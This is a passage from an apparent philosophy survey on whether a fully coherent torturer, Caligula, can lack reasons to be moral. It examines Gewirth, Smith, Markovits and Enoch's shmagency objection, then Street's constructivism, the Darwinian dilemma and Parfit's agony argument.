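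The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, finds the mistake in the same place. He accepts that if being an agent is enough to give Caligula a right, it is enough to give everyone that right, but he denies that Caligula has to claim a right at all. As an agent, Caligula can reasonably say "Let nobody interfere with my freedom". He must then agree that the prisoner can say it just as reasonably, but agreeing that the prisoner's demand is rational gives Caligula no reason to obey it.

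Gewirth's defenders might answer that if Caligula doesn't forbid others to interfere with him, he permits it. Williams replies that this is true only of someone who is already making rules. We can take whatever a legal code doesn't mention to be permitted, but where there is no code, nothing is either permitted or forbidden. Williams cites the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is too when he kills it, because he is defending himself and not a right.

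Caligula makes rules because he is an emperor, but Williams points out that someone with the power to enforce laws could make ones that suited him. Gewirth's argument works only if Caligula asks what laws he could reasonably expect others to accept if nobody had any power over anybody else. Unless Caligula already cares about justice, he has no reason to decide what to do by imagining that he has no power over others.

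### Can Gewirth's argument be repaired?

In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Deryck Beyleveld, who published a book defending Gewirth in 1991, says that Williams attacked the wrong argument. Beyleveld starts from the principle that anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end, rather than from the fact that agents want freedom. Caligula needs freedom whatever his purposes are, so he *ought* to defend it for as long as he wants to go on acting.

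In one of his objections, Williams asked why an agent who claims a right to freedom because he wants it should not also claim a right to succeed in all his projects. Caligula wants his evening at the rack at least as much as he wants his freedom. Beyleveld can answer that Caligula could give up the rack and take up something else, but would need freedom for that too.

Beyleveld still has to derive what the guards ought to do from what Caligula ought to do. He relies on Gewirth's principle that if someone ought to do something by a certain criterion, then by the same criterion he ought to have the means of doing it. Caligula ought to defend his freedom, and he can't if the guards lock him up, so the guards ought not to lock him up. Beyleveld adds that they ought to refrain for the sake of Caligula's purposes, not their own.

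But an "ought" of this kind gives the guards no reason to do anything. A householder ought, by the criterion of a burglar's purposes, to leave the burglar's torch alone, which means only that the burglary will go better if she does. She can agree and still take the torch. Similarly, Caligula can agree that he ought, by the criterion of the prisoner's purposes, to loosen the rack, and still not loosen it.

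Beyleveld has another argument for the step, based on the attitudes an agent can consistently have. Caligula must oppose anyone taking his freedom against his will. Beyleveld says that if Caligula regarded this as neither permissible nor impermissible, he would be leaving himself free not to oppose it. Beyleveld concludes that Caligula has to regard it as impermissible. But the chess player is committed to protecting her queen even though no rule forbids her opponent to take it. She is committed because she wants to win, just as Caligula is committed to protecting his freedom because he wants to torture people.

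Beyleveld's newest argument concerns the source of these commitments. Caligula and the prisoner must each defend his own freedom simply because he is an agent. Beyleveld concludes that both must recognise agency as an authority that puts each person in charge of what happens to himself. If Caligula overrides the prisoner's will, he rejects an authority that he relies on in his own case.

Beyleveld considers the reply that Caligula merely makes it impossible for the prisoner to defend himself, as an earthquake might. He answers that an earthquake has no will, whereas Caligula would be putting his own will in charge of the prisoner's body. This difference is real, but it supports Beyleveld's argument only if Caligula has already agreed that the prisoner's will should be in charge. Caligula has agreed only that the prisoner has every reason to resist, and he chains the prisoner for that reason.

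Gewirth's argument therefore seems to fail at the fourth step, even in Beyleveld's version. Most philosophers appear to agree, since Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges that the argument has met with "widespread scepticism". He defends the more cautious claim that anyone who accepts both the first stage of Gewirth's argument and that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must interpret human rights as protecting what agents need. That may well be true, but Caligula does not accept that human beings are equal.

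### Reasons to take the means to any end

In 2019 Sem de Maagt used a similar starting point for a more modest purpose, to answer Street's objection that the claim "an agent must value his humanity" either assumes an independent normative truth or gives nobody a reason. He suggests that a constructivist can understand this "must" in terms of means and ends.

1. Anyone who pursues an end has reason to take the necessary means to it, or else to give up the end.
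2. Some means, such as being alive, are necessary for every end.
3. So anyone who pursues any end at all has reason to secure those means, whatever his end is.

Street accepts the first premise, and her theory depends on it. That premise is why Caligula had to spare the popular senator. De Maagt concludes that Street must either accept categorical reasons or give up her own account of reasons.

These reasons are categorical in that nobody can escape them by adopting different ends. But they still get their force from the ends people happen to have. Caligula has reason to stay alive because he wants to torture people, and a doctor does because she wants to cure them. Street can accept this without abandoning Humean constructivism, because a reason to stay alive is not a *moral* requirement.

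The reason may be weak even for the agent himself. De Maagt concedes that someone who wants to kill himself has reason to stay alive only until he has done it. He hopes to find more substantial necessities, such as freedom, and perhaps a political order in which nobody is subject to another person's will. Caligula might be safer under such an order, since absolute rulers tend to be vulnerable to their own guards. But people have pursued all sorts of ends under tyrants, so such an order cannot be necessary for acting at all.

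De Maagt says explicitly that he is defending categorical reasons, and that duties to other people need a further argument. If someone supplied that argument, each agent's reason to protect his own life would become a reason to protect everyone's. Until then, Caligula has a categorical reason to look after himself so that he can go on torturing people.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, tries to supply the step to other people. As a constitutivist, he hopes to derive norms for action from what it is to be an agent. His definition of constitutivism in *The Magic of Constitutivism* leaves open which reasons the derivation will produce, and some constitutivists might end up with hedonism. Smith thinks it produces something like Kantian morality. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out Smith's reasoning, which applies to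 Caligula as follows.

1. To understand what an agent is, we have to know what makes a good one, just as we do with toasters. A good agent is good at knowing the world he lives in and at getting what he ultimately wants in it.
2. These two abilities can conflict. Suppose Caligula wants to believe that he is a god. To be sure of satisfying this desire, he would have to ignore any evidence against it.
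3. An ideal agent would have a stronger desire not to interfere with his own reasoning. The stronger desire would settle the conflict and make his mind more coherent.
4. The same conflict could arise tomorrow. So an ideal agent also wants to protect his future reasoning, and to make sure that he will still be able to reason.
5. He depends on other people's not interfering with him, as he depends on himself, and it would be arbitrary to treat the two cases differently. So he wants not to interfere with any agent's exercise of these abilities, and to help every agent to have them.
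6. What Caligula has reason to do depends on what his ideal counterpart would want. So he has reason to leave his prisoners' abilities alone.

Smith argues that Caligula lacks some desires that an ideal agent would have, so he doesn't need to find a contradiction among the things Caligula already values. This makes his argument harder to answer by showing that Caligula's values fit together.

*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* reports Michael Bukoski's objections to both halves of the argument and holds that Smith can answer them. Bukoski objects that Smith needs indefensible premises to show that an ideal agent would have these particular desires. He also objects that, even if an ideal agent had them, Smith's account of reasons could not show why those desires should matter to the rest of us.

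The fifth step seems to be the weakest. Caligula's ability to reason well does depend on other people, because his cooks could drug him and his spies could lie to him. But *their* desire not to interfere with *him* is what protects it. If everyone else in Rome had the desires that Smith recommends, Caligula's mind would be safe whatever he himself wanted.

Davis suggests that Caligula's abilities might come to depend on any agent, so he would be more secure if he cared about them all. This gives Caligula a reason to keep his spies clear-headed, and perhaps to be careful with strangers who might one day be useful, but no reason to care about a prisoner who will never leave the cellar. It does not seem arbitrary for him to treat the spies and the prisoner differently, since only the spies' reasoning helps him to know the world.

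Smith has another argument for the step, which Davis mentions briefly. Suppose that someone changes so much while thinking something through that he is no longer the same person at the end. The reasons for wanting the thinking to go well still apply, so it seems that an agent should care about more than the reasoning of people identical to him. This may be right, but it supports concern only for whoever continues the agent's own train of thought, and the prisoner doesn't continue it.

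In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people have normative reasons only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls his earlier approach a dead end. He grants that, on the face of it, people can want very different things for their own sake without any lack of coherence or unity. Street says much the same about her eccentrics.

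Smith still thinks that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements, and he now defends this with an argument modelled on Descartes. Someone who asks whether he can know anything by reflection alone has a desire to find out and a belief about how to do so. When he discovers that he exists, he has satisfied that desire by acting on that belief, so he also discovers that he is an agent. Smith concludes that either we have no thoughts, or we are agents in a knowable world who are subject to moral requirements.

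Caligula can follow this reasoning and agree that he is an agent, but he will still ask why being an agent brings moral requirements. If the answer is that an ideal agent wants to protect everyone's rational abilities, the new argument depends on the same disputed step as the old one.

### Markovits on internal reasons

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits tries to reach Kantian conclusions while accepting a principle that usually helps the villains, Williams's view that all reasons are internal. On this view, an agent has a reason only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from the motivations he already has. Markovits also agrees that the standards of sound deliberation are procedural and do not tell him at the start what to value. But she thinks that if he deliberates well enough, he will find that he is committed to valuing humanity in everyone.

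Markovits starts from the agent's confidence that his ends are worth pursuing. He can question his ends, as he can his beliefs, and he should look for what justifies them. Like Kant, she traces their value to the value of the person who has them. An agent who thinks his ends matter for this reason has no good grounds for thinking that only his own humanity counts.

A Kantian could support the last step by comparing it to belief. Suppose Caligula thinks it will rain and his astrologer thinks it won't. It would be irrational for Caligula to claim that his opinion is more likely to be true simply because it is his. The Kantian could argue that it is just as irrational for him to claim that his ends matter more simply because they are his.

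Williams gives a good argument that they do not. When people ask what to believe, they are trying to find the truth, which is the same for everyone. If I ask whether I should think that strontium is a metal, I am asking whether anyone should, and if Caligula and the astrologer disagree about whether it will rain, they cannot both be right. But when an agent decides what to do, he is choosing his own action, which will come from his own desires. He can step back and examine those desires, but they are still his. So Caligula can have reason to turn the rack while the prisoner has reason to stop him.

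Markovits could reply that Caligula must justify his ends as well as examine them. But Caligula can give the answer he gave to Korsgaard, that torture is worth pursuing for its own sake, and a purely procedural standard cannot rule that answer out. Accepting that all reasons are internal doesn't help, because Markovits then has to find the value of the prisoner's humanity somewhere in Caligula's existing motivations.

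### Why be an agent?

David Enoch, a robust realist, raised an objection in 2006 that would apply even if one of these derivations succeeded. He imagined a "shmagent", a being who lacks whatever constitutivists say is essential to agents but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If Smith convinced Caligula that a good agent would never use the rack, Caligula could reply that he would rather be a shmagent, and ask what reason he has to be an agent instead.

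Constitutivists usually reply that he cannot opt out of being an agent. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating and looking for reasons, which is what agents do. By contrast, a person can ask why he should play chess without playing it.

Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. A person might play half-heartedly and under protest, without making its aims his own. A conscript, for example, may be unable to leave the army and still see no reason to be a good soldier. Enoch thinks constitutivists need a reason to be an agent, and that our inability to escape agency does not supply one.

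In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right as a general point, since someone can have a reason to keep a foolish promise even though he had no reason to make it.

But it does not follow that every standard for agents gives them reasons. Smith lists burglars alongside toasters as things we can assess as good or bad of their kind, and a clumsy burglar has no reason to improve unless he has some further interest in burgling well. In *Constitutivism*, a later chapter on Smith's view, Enoch calls the constitutivist idea natural and attractive because it promises to explain reasons without mysterious facts. Constitutivists can fulfill that promise only by showing that the standards for agents do more than determine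 whether someone is a good or bad agent.

Leffler thinks the usual reply to Enoch, that the shmagent defeats himself, is defensible, but that the objection comes back in new forms. In *Rationality, Shmationality* he extends the objection to the norms of structural rationality, which concern how an agent's attitudes fit together. If the extension works, Humeans as well as Kantians have a problem, because someone could ask why he should care about coherence at all.

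Caligula plans carefully, corrects his mistakes and takes the means to his ends, so he is an agent in any ordinary sense, and he has no wish to be anything else. If constitutivists mean only this by agency, he cannot escape it, but nothing in it forbids torture. Agency does forbid torture if they define it to include respect for other people's rational abilities, but then he can escape it, because he already acts without that respect. The counterexample needs Enoch's objection, that someone could ask why he should be an agent at all, only if ordinary agency can be shown to lead to the more demanding kind.

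| Argument | What it secures if sound | Where Caligula gets off |
|---|---|---|
| Gewirth | Every agent must grant all agents rights to freedom and well-being | He needs freedom, but does not claim that others have a duty to leave him free |
| De Maagt | Every agent has reason to secure the means to any end, such as staying alive | He accepts the conclusion, which includes no duty to anyone else |
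| Smith | Every agent has reason not to interfere with anyone's rational abilities, and to help people to have them | He protects his own abilities, and other people's only when they are useful to him |
| Markovits | Every agent has an internal reason to value humanity in everyone | He values torture for its own sake, and does not trace its value to his humanity |

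## If consistency does not rule Caligula out, which values are left to chance?

None of the arguments so far shows that Caligula must value his prisoners to be coherent. Street expected them to fail. On her view, a person's reasons ultimately depend on the values they happened to start with, and Caligula happened to start with a love of torture. This seems to make morality a matter of luck. How much of it is luck depends on where reflection can lead people from their starting values, and on how much those values differ from person to person.

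### Reflection has to start somewhere

Greif retells Street's simplest example, about two imaginary organisms with one conscious value each. One values survival and the other values its own death. When they come across a poisonous plant, the first has reason to leave it alone and the second has reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous. But neither organism's value is mistaken, because the organism has no other value to check it against.

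People have many values, so they can check some against others. A judge who is proud of her severity may ask whether she is merely cruel, and use her idea of fairness to answer. She can later question that idea too, but only by relying on something else she values. She can question any of her values, but not all of them at once, because she would have nothing left to judge with. On Street's view, asking whether her values as a whole are correct is like asking whether a mountain is taller, without saying taller than what.

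The judge's starting values may not settle her reasons when those values conflict. Greif gives a further reason to doubt that Street's rule of giving priority to the deeper value is part of what valuing is. Joe cares more about his long-term health than about smoking, but he reasons from his love of smoking to the conclusion that he needn't live long. He still counts as valuing, though he does it badly.

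A realist will also say that the judge can sensibly ask whether all her values are mistaken. Someone who has checked her rulers against each other can still wonder whether they are all slightly too short. So the argument about reflection shows that our deepest values are a matter of chance only if there are no independent truths for them to match.

If consistency does not require any particular values, ours are contingent. We could have had different values and, as Street accepts in her 2012 article, different reasons too. But contingent values need not be optional. Suppose that Marta, a nurse, cares above all about relieving pain. With other genes or other parents she might have cared about something else, but she cannot simply decide to start enjoying other people's pain. If someone offers her a pill that would make her love torture, she has conclusive reason to refuse it, because what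 she would do after taking it is wrong by her present values.

It is harder to say whether Marta's values are arbitrary. She didn't pick them at random, and many of her other convictions support them. On Street's view, though, no fact made her values a better starting point than Caligula's. He can say everything about torture that she says about relieving pain, and he has just as good a reason to refuse a pill that would make him kind.

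Suppose Marta swallows the pill by mistake. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, points out that Street ties a person's reasons at any time to her judgements at that time. On Street's view, then, the new Marta has reason to torture her patients. The old Marta had every reason to prevent this, but she could not truly say that the new one would be making a mistake. Greif objects that the theory doesn't let us evaluate our distant past and future selves.

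### Why Street does not return to realism

A realist can say that Marta started in a better place because pain really is bad. Street replies with an evolutionary argument she published in 2006, known as the Darwinian dilemma. It starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who thought they had reason to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so, unsurprisingly, nearly everyone thinks so now. Charles Darwin remarked in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

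Street asks realists how natural selection is related to the independent truths they believe in. She thinks they have two options.

- *Chance*: selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would then be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up close to it, so most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
- *Tracking*: selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth about value, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who judged that they had reason to feed their children were more likely to feed them, and the children were more likely to survive. This is a simpler and clearer explanation, and it doesn't mention independent truths at all.

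Street thinks constructivists escape the dilemma. If a person's reasons depend on her values, whatever shaped those values can't have led her far from the truth about her reasons.

Even if both options are as bad as Street says, the argument proves less than she wants. As Berker notes, it would show only that either there are no independent truths about value or we don't know them. Street dismisses the second possibility as implausible, but Guardo doubts that being unattractive makes a view false.

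Berker also thinks that realists have a better option. Suppose you tell a friend that you will stay at home tomorrow. She believes you, and you do stay at home. Neither her belief nor your staying at home caused the other, but the match is no coincidence, because your intention explains both. Similarly, the fact that food keeps children alive and well may explain both why selection favoured parents who valued feeding their children and why parents have a reason to feed them. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation.

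Street makes two objections to such explanations. The realist assumes that a child's welfare gives its parents reasons, and natural selection has influenced this assumption too, so the dilemma arises again. The explanation is also circular. Street compares it to arguing that there are six chairs and a table in the room, that we see them with eyesight produced by evolution, and that our eyesight must therefore be reliable. A proper defence of our eyesight would explain why creatures that could detect solid objects were more likely to survive.

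Berker replies that both objections apply equally to Street. Her solution to the dilemma relies on the principle that people's reasons depend on their own judgements, and evolution may also have influenced us to accept that principle.

He adds that Street's explanation covers only a person's judgements about her *own* reasons. When Street says that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people, Caligula's values rather than hers make this true, so the fact is independent of her mind. She can know it only by applying her principle to the facts about Caligula. But a realist can argue in the same way, by starting from the principle that agony gives everyone a reason to stop it, applying this to the facts about the prisoner, and concluding that Caligula has reason to stop.

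Street answers that her principle doesn't rest on any particular values, because an alien with completely different values could reach it by the same arguments. Berker doubts this because the Darwinian dilemma itself relies on judgements about what makes one explanation better than another. He also describes an alien who is more deeply convinced that Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture than of anything else about reasons. Such an alien would not be committed to Street's conclusion.

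Berker thinks both sides ultimately face an old problem that has little to do with evolution. Nobody can show that their most basic ways of forming beliefs are reliable without using them. He thinks this is true even of the better defence of eyesight, which he compares to a history book of unknown origin that explains, halfway through, how people destroyed all the inaccurate books of its kind. That story gives us no reason to trust the book.

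This seems to put realists and constructivists on an equal footing, but it gives nobody a reason to become a realist. Intelligent hive bees could explain in the same way why killing their brothers was both useful to the hive and their duty. We and the bees would each say that the other had started from a false principle.

### Is there one truth that every valuer must accept?

Street later claimed that one truth about reasons, constructivism itself, follows from every possible standpoint. She thought the Darwinian dilemma gives every valuer conclusive reason to accept it. This would answer a familiar complaint about theories like hers. If truths about reasons hold only relative to a standpoint, and constructivism is one of those truths, realists could say that it is false relative to their standpoint and ignore it. They couldn't say this if constructivism followed from every standpoint, including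 theirs.

Guardo argues that this claim contradicts Street's constructivism about epistemic reasons, which are reasons that support the truth of a belief.

1. If constructivism about epistemic reasons is true, what a believer has reason to conclude depends on her own standards.
2. The Darwinian dilemma relies on certain standards. One is that we should prefer scientific hypotheses that are simpler, clearer and explain more. Another is that we should accept that a conclusion is very likely if it is very likely given what we already accept.
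3. There could be a believer whose standpoint doesn't support these standards.
4. The dilemma would not be sound relative to her standpoint, so it would give her no conclusive reason to accept constructivism.

Street could try to resist the third step by denying that such a person has beliefs. She says something similar about the patient who sees no reason to have the operation she needs. In reply, Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually draws the conclusions that her beliefs support, unless they would make her severely depressed. Concluding that most value judgements are false would do that. Shannon is peculiar, but she plainly has beliefs. It is even easier to imagine a believer who doesn't care which scientific hypothesis is simplest.

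The argument seems to work. Shannon is an exception to Street's claim about every possible believer, just as Caligula is to Korsgaard's claim about every possible valuer. Street has to give up either constructivism about epistemic reasons or the claim that her theory follows from every standpoint.

Guardo would give up the second, and he thinks she would lose little by it. Actual realists do care about simplicity and evidence, so they can't answer the dilemma as Shannon can. He has another reply to the complaint that realists could ignore constructivism. He had reason to eat some cookies one morning because he likes chocolate, but that fact is not itself a judgement about what anyone has reason to do. In the same way, constructivism can affect which judgements about reasons are true without being one of them, so it need not apply to itself.

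Even if Street had been right, that would not have helped Caligula's prisoners. He could readily accept constructivism, since it implies that he has conclusive reason to torture them.

### What people share

Street thinks that in practice people have many of the same reasons because they share a human nature. But this agreement is contingent and doesn't extend to someone who lacks the usual feelings. Other constructivists have therefore looked for a firmer basis for agreement than shared feelings, even if it did not hold for every possible valuer.

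One suggestion is that certain reasons apply to all social beings because they follow from evaluating things as social beings do. Caligula is a social being, since he gives orders, makes bargains and cares what his guards think of him. But he can follow the norms he needs to deal with his guards without applying them to the prisoners in the cellar. For the argument to cover the prisoners, its defenders would have to show that social life commits Caligula to norms that apply to everyone, including people whose cooperation he doesn't need. The argument would not apply to a torturer who was not a social being.

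In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) argues that Street and Korsgaard overlook what lies between a person's particular values and the reasoning that all agents share. Much of our thinking depends on habits we absorb from our society. He compares these habits to the grammar of a speaker's language, which she did not choose and can't change at will, although she could have grown up speaking another language.

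Walden's example is Igor, who belongs to an honour culture and has just been insulted. Igor values his honour, so he seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's principle gives him a reason to take only necessary means, and a duel isn't strictly necessary. Igor could save his honour by humiliating the man with a clever trick, or by persuading his neighbours that duelling is stupid. Walden replies that Igor's upbringing has made these alternatives unthinkable for him, so the duel is necessary relative to how he sees his options, and he does have a reason to issue the challenge.

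Walden thinks morality can work in the same way. A society that examines and reforms its own rules can raise people so that stealing a wallet doesn't usually occur to them. He says they then have no reason to steal it, whatever their particular values are. This would make some moral reasons firmer than preferences, because someone who wanted to lose those reasons would have to retrain the way she thinks.

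But Walden concedes that professional burglars can retrain themselves and that people can leave a moral community altogether. Caligula has no trouble thinking of torture as an option. Habits of this kind can also support the villains' reasons. If Igor's upbringing gives him a reason to fight a duel, then Salvatore's years in the Mafia may have given him a stronger reason to kill Enzo by making it the only option he can take seriously.

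Hopster suggests that constructivists should call a moral judgement objective if it stays true from one standpoint to another, a property he calls standpoint-invariance. Realists, by contrast, call a judgement objective if it is true independently of anyone's attitudes. Hopster thinks his definition fits ordinary moral talk, because people treat some moral questions as more objective than others. He cites an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2013) in which participants decided for themselves which questions were moral. They treated the acceptability of early abortion as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with between 60 and 85 per cent for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday.

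These figures support the idea that people treat objectivity as a matter of degree, but they are weaker evidence that people understand it as invariance. Experiments of this kind ask whether one side of a disagreement must be mistaken, and someone could answer yes because she believes in independent moral facts. In any case, a judgement that held from every human standpoint except Caligula's would be almost perfectly invariant, but he would still have no reason to act on it.

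Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, adds history to Street's theory. He thinks moral values are like money or football tournaments, which exist because people have built up practices. No individual can abolish them by refusing to take part. The principle that all human beings have equal dignity came out of long disputes in which people demanded justice, and Maclure finds it hard to imagine that we could now lose it except by force. For disputed questions, he recommends looking for the answer that best fits our other considered judgements. On assisted dying, for example, he thinks we should bear in mind that we already let patients refuse life-saving treatment.

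This explains how a moral rule can be contingent and still apply to people who reject it. If Caligula ruled a country today, he would violate its moral norms, and other people could blame him whatever he valued. But the norm of equal dignity can apply to him without giving him any reason, in Street's sense, to follow it. Similarly, a banknote is still money when a hermit finds it, even though he may have no reason to pick it up.

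History also offers less protection to the victims of the real Caligula. He ruled a society that kept slaves and watched men kill each other for entertainment. Greif argues that Street's theory is just relativism in which moral truth varies between individuals. Relying on a society's shared practices may only make it vary between societies instead. Maclure can reply that people may criticise some of their society's norms by comparing them with others it holds. But that works only if those other norms are better, and a society could be as consistently cruel as Caligula.

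### Would loss or joy change him?

In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), Street also considers a problem that all of us face, whatever our values. Each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love, and she asks how we can live in full awareness of this without falling into despair or denial. She connects this practical question with the theoretical question of whether there can be a strong form of ethical objectivity that doesn't depend on mysterious facts.

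A constructivist might start from the fact that any mortal creature that values something can lose it. If there were one best way to come to terms with this possibility, every such creature would have reason to adopt it, whatever its values. And if that way involved caring less about one's own projects and more about other people, Caligula would have a reason to change.

Caligula will certainly face loss, because he will grow old, and his guards may kill him before that. But he could deal with this by reminding himself that all pleasures end and by enjoying torture while he can. The Caligula whose only policy is to maximise suffering might train a successor and die content. Sharing a predicament with someone also does not always give a person reason to help him. Two men on a sinking ship with one lifejacket may fight over it. So the constructivist would have to show that Caligula cannot come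 to terms with loss unless he cares about his prisoners, who will lose everything too.

Mitchell discusses the objection, developed from one of Dorsey's, that Humean constructivism makes our moral reasons radically contingent. He grants that the theory conflicts with some of our ordinary convictions about this, but thinks we can tolerate the conflict. In response, he also explores a revised theory, "enlightened constructivism", on which a person's reasons depend only on the values she holds during what psychologists call peak experiences, short periods of intense happiness and apparent insight. His example is someone who watches the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro and feels a boundless love for all conscious creatures.

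Such experiences may well make people kinder, but Caligula might have one while torturing a prisoner in the cellar who screams louder than any before him. If Mitchell counts that experience, Caligula's reasons stay as they were. If Mitchell counts only experiences of love, he needs to explain why they have more authority over Caligula than the experiences Caligula actually has. As a constructivist, he cannot simply say that love is better than cruelty.

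## Is our verdict on Caligula evidence for moral realism?

A moral realist can do without the arguments from consistency. She grants that Caligula's values fit together, and says that he is wrong all the same. Street cannot say this, so the realist can use Caligula against her:

1. Caligula has decisive reason not to torture his prisoners.
2. If everyone's reasons depended on their own attitudes, a fully coherent Caligula would have no such reason.
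3. So not everyone's reasons depend on their own attitudes.

Kantians deny the second premise. Street accepts it and denies the first.

If the first premise is true, Street's theory is false. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than realism, because it rules out only theories that tie a person's reasons to *his own* attitudes. Perhaps Caligula's reasons depend on what an impartial spectator would want him to do. Gibbard, who plans not to torture even if he were Caligula, can also accept the first premise, and he does not believe in independent moral facts. The realist needs other arguments against these views.

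Russ Shafer-Landau argues along these lines in *Moral Realism* (2003). He describes people so bent on cruelty that none of their present motives would lead them to do what morality requires, and he holds that they still have reason to stop.

In a 2014 essay, David Enoch defends moral objectivity with a joke. A child says she is glad she hates spinach, because if she liked it she would eat it, and spinach is disgusting. This is funny because spinach is disgusting only to people who hate it. But suppose a woman says she is glad she wasn't born in ancient Rome, because she would have enjoyed watching gladiators kill each other, and that would have been wrong. Her remark isn't funny, and Enoch takes this kind of contrast as a sign that we treat moral questions as objective.

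The contrast is real, but Street can explain it. We judge an imagined life in Rome by the values we have now, just as Marta the nurse relied on her present values when she refused the pill that would make her love torture. The joke tests whether we let our verdicts vary with our tastes, not whether someone with Roman tastes had a reason to stay away from the arena.

### Parfit's argument from agony

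Derek Parfit looked for a case where the first premise is harder to deny. His target is subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what she wants or cares about. Street's constructivism counts as a version of it here, although she starts from judgements about reasons, not from desires. As Sobel notes in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), many subjectivists already accept that a person may have no reason to be moral. It is much harder to accept that a person may have no reason to avoid her own agony.

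Parfit's first example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man knows he will regret booking a painful operation for a Tuesday, but he doesn't care about the regret either. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell takes the example to show that we can criticise a person's ends as well as his means.

A subjectivist can reply that the man draws an arbitrary distinction, since pain feels the same on Tuesdays as on other days, and that rationality forbids arbitrary distinctions. This requirement concerns how his desires fit together, so the subjectivist need not call any single desire irrational. But the man could satisfy it by ceasing to care about his future agony on *any* day, and Chappell thinks this would only compound his error. Caligula became more consistent in much the same way when he decided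 to torture his old tutor along with everybody else.

The agony argument in *On What Matters* (2011) drops the restriction to Tuesdays from Parfit's case of Future Tuesday Indifference. Its premise is that we all have reason now to want to avoid future agony and to try to avoid it. But a man might not care about his future agony, even if he knew all the facts and had thought it over. Subjectivism implies that he then has no reason to avoid it, so on this argument subjectivism is false.

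Parfit uses "agony" to mean having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. According to Sobel, Parfit thinks that we have no reasons for liking or disliking sensations, and that pain would not be bad if we didn't mind it. So even for Parfit, the badness of the rack depends partly on the prisoner's dislike of what he feels. But he thinks the fact that agony gives us reason to avoid it does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

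Half of the argument seems not to apply to Street. Chappell objects that subjectivists give people no reason to *want* anything, since they take desires as given and ask only how to satisfy them. But Street's theory covers reasons to value things as well as reasons to act. If someone's judgement that agony is worth avoiding survives scrutiny from her own standpoint, she has reason to want to avoid it. Street's theory has difficulty only with someone who makes no such judgement.

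Sobel accepts that everyone has reason to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can explain why. A man in agony wants it to stop, which gives him a reason to stop it. Sobel adds the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. So if the man will be in agony on Tuesday, he has a reason on Monday to prevent it. Parfit objects that disliking a sensation is not a kind of desire. For example, we can want to avoid next week's pain, but we can dislike only what we are feeling now. Sobel replies that this shows only that dislikes differ from some desires, so they could still be desires of another kind.

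Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Sobel's principle has unacceptable implications. Suppose a scholar learns that she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and devote herself to making money. By Sobel's principle, she has reason to start helping her future self get rich, even if that life doesn't attract her. Shemmer also finds Sobel's defence of the principle circular. Sobel says that following it serves our own concerns, but this assumes that our future concerns already count, which is the point in dispute. Shemmer lists Street among those who think that only our present attitudes are sources of reasons, so Street couldn't use the principle anyway.

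Shemmer also doubts Parfit's starting point. A young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope may say that he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. Shemmer thinks we treat future harms as strong reasons in some cases, weak reasons in others and sometimes no reason at all, without regarding all of this variation as irrational. He says the same about agony, but this is less convincing because the mountaineer gets a feeling of freedom in exchange for the risk, while Parfit's man gets nothing for his agony.

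But Caligula could agree with all of this. He cares very much about his own future agony, and spared the senator partly to avoid it. The realist has to give him a reason to prevent *other people's* agony.

Parfit's earlier attack on egoism suggests how she might do it. An egoist thinks we must care about all our own future pain but need not care about anyone else's. He can say future pain matters because pain is bad for how it feels, and a delay doesn't change how it feels. But neither does its belonging to someone else. So if the Tuesday man is wrong to discount pain because of when it occurs, Caligula seems wrong to discount it because of who feels it.

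This counts against the view that reason requires prudence but not morality, which Street doesn't hold. As Chappell explains, Parfit thought a theory was structurally sounder if it treated "I" and "now" alike, by making reasons relative to both or to neither. Street's theory makes reasons relative to both, because a person's reasons depend on her own judgements at the time. Street avoids the inconsistency by denying that the Tuesday man must care about his Tuesdays, just as she denies that Caligula must care about his prisoners.

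### Imagining the eccentric in full

Street replies to Parfit that we haven't properly imagined the character he describes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* sets out the two ways she fills in the story.

In one version, the man's indifference ends at midnight, so his Tuesday self wants to cancel the operation his earlier selves booked. If we think something is wrong here, it may be because the earlier selves are mistreating the Tuesday self, not because any of them is reasoning badly.

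In the other, the man remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels the knife but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't suffer as other people would, so he is quite sensible to have his operations on Tuesdays.

On both readings, Caligula seems less irrational. Street thinks the same will happen with other ideally coherent eccentrics. Hopster quotes her as saying that if we imagine one accurately, he will look more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being.

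In his blog post, Chappell objects that Street's calm man, whom he calls Indy, is not the man Parfit had in mind. Suppose somebody locks Indy in a dungeon where he cannot tell what day it is. One morning he notices that pain no longer bothers him and infers that it must be Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on any belief about the day. He may prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as most of us would.

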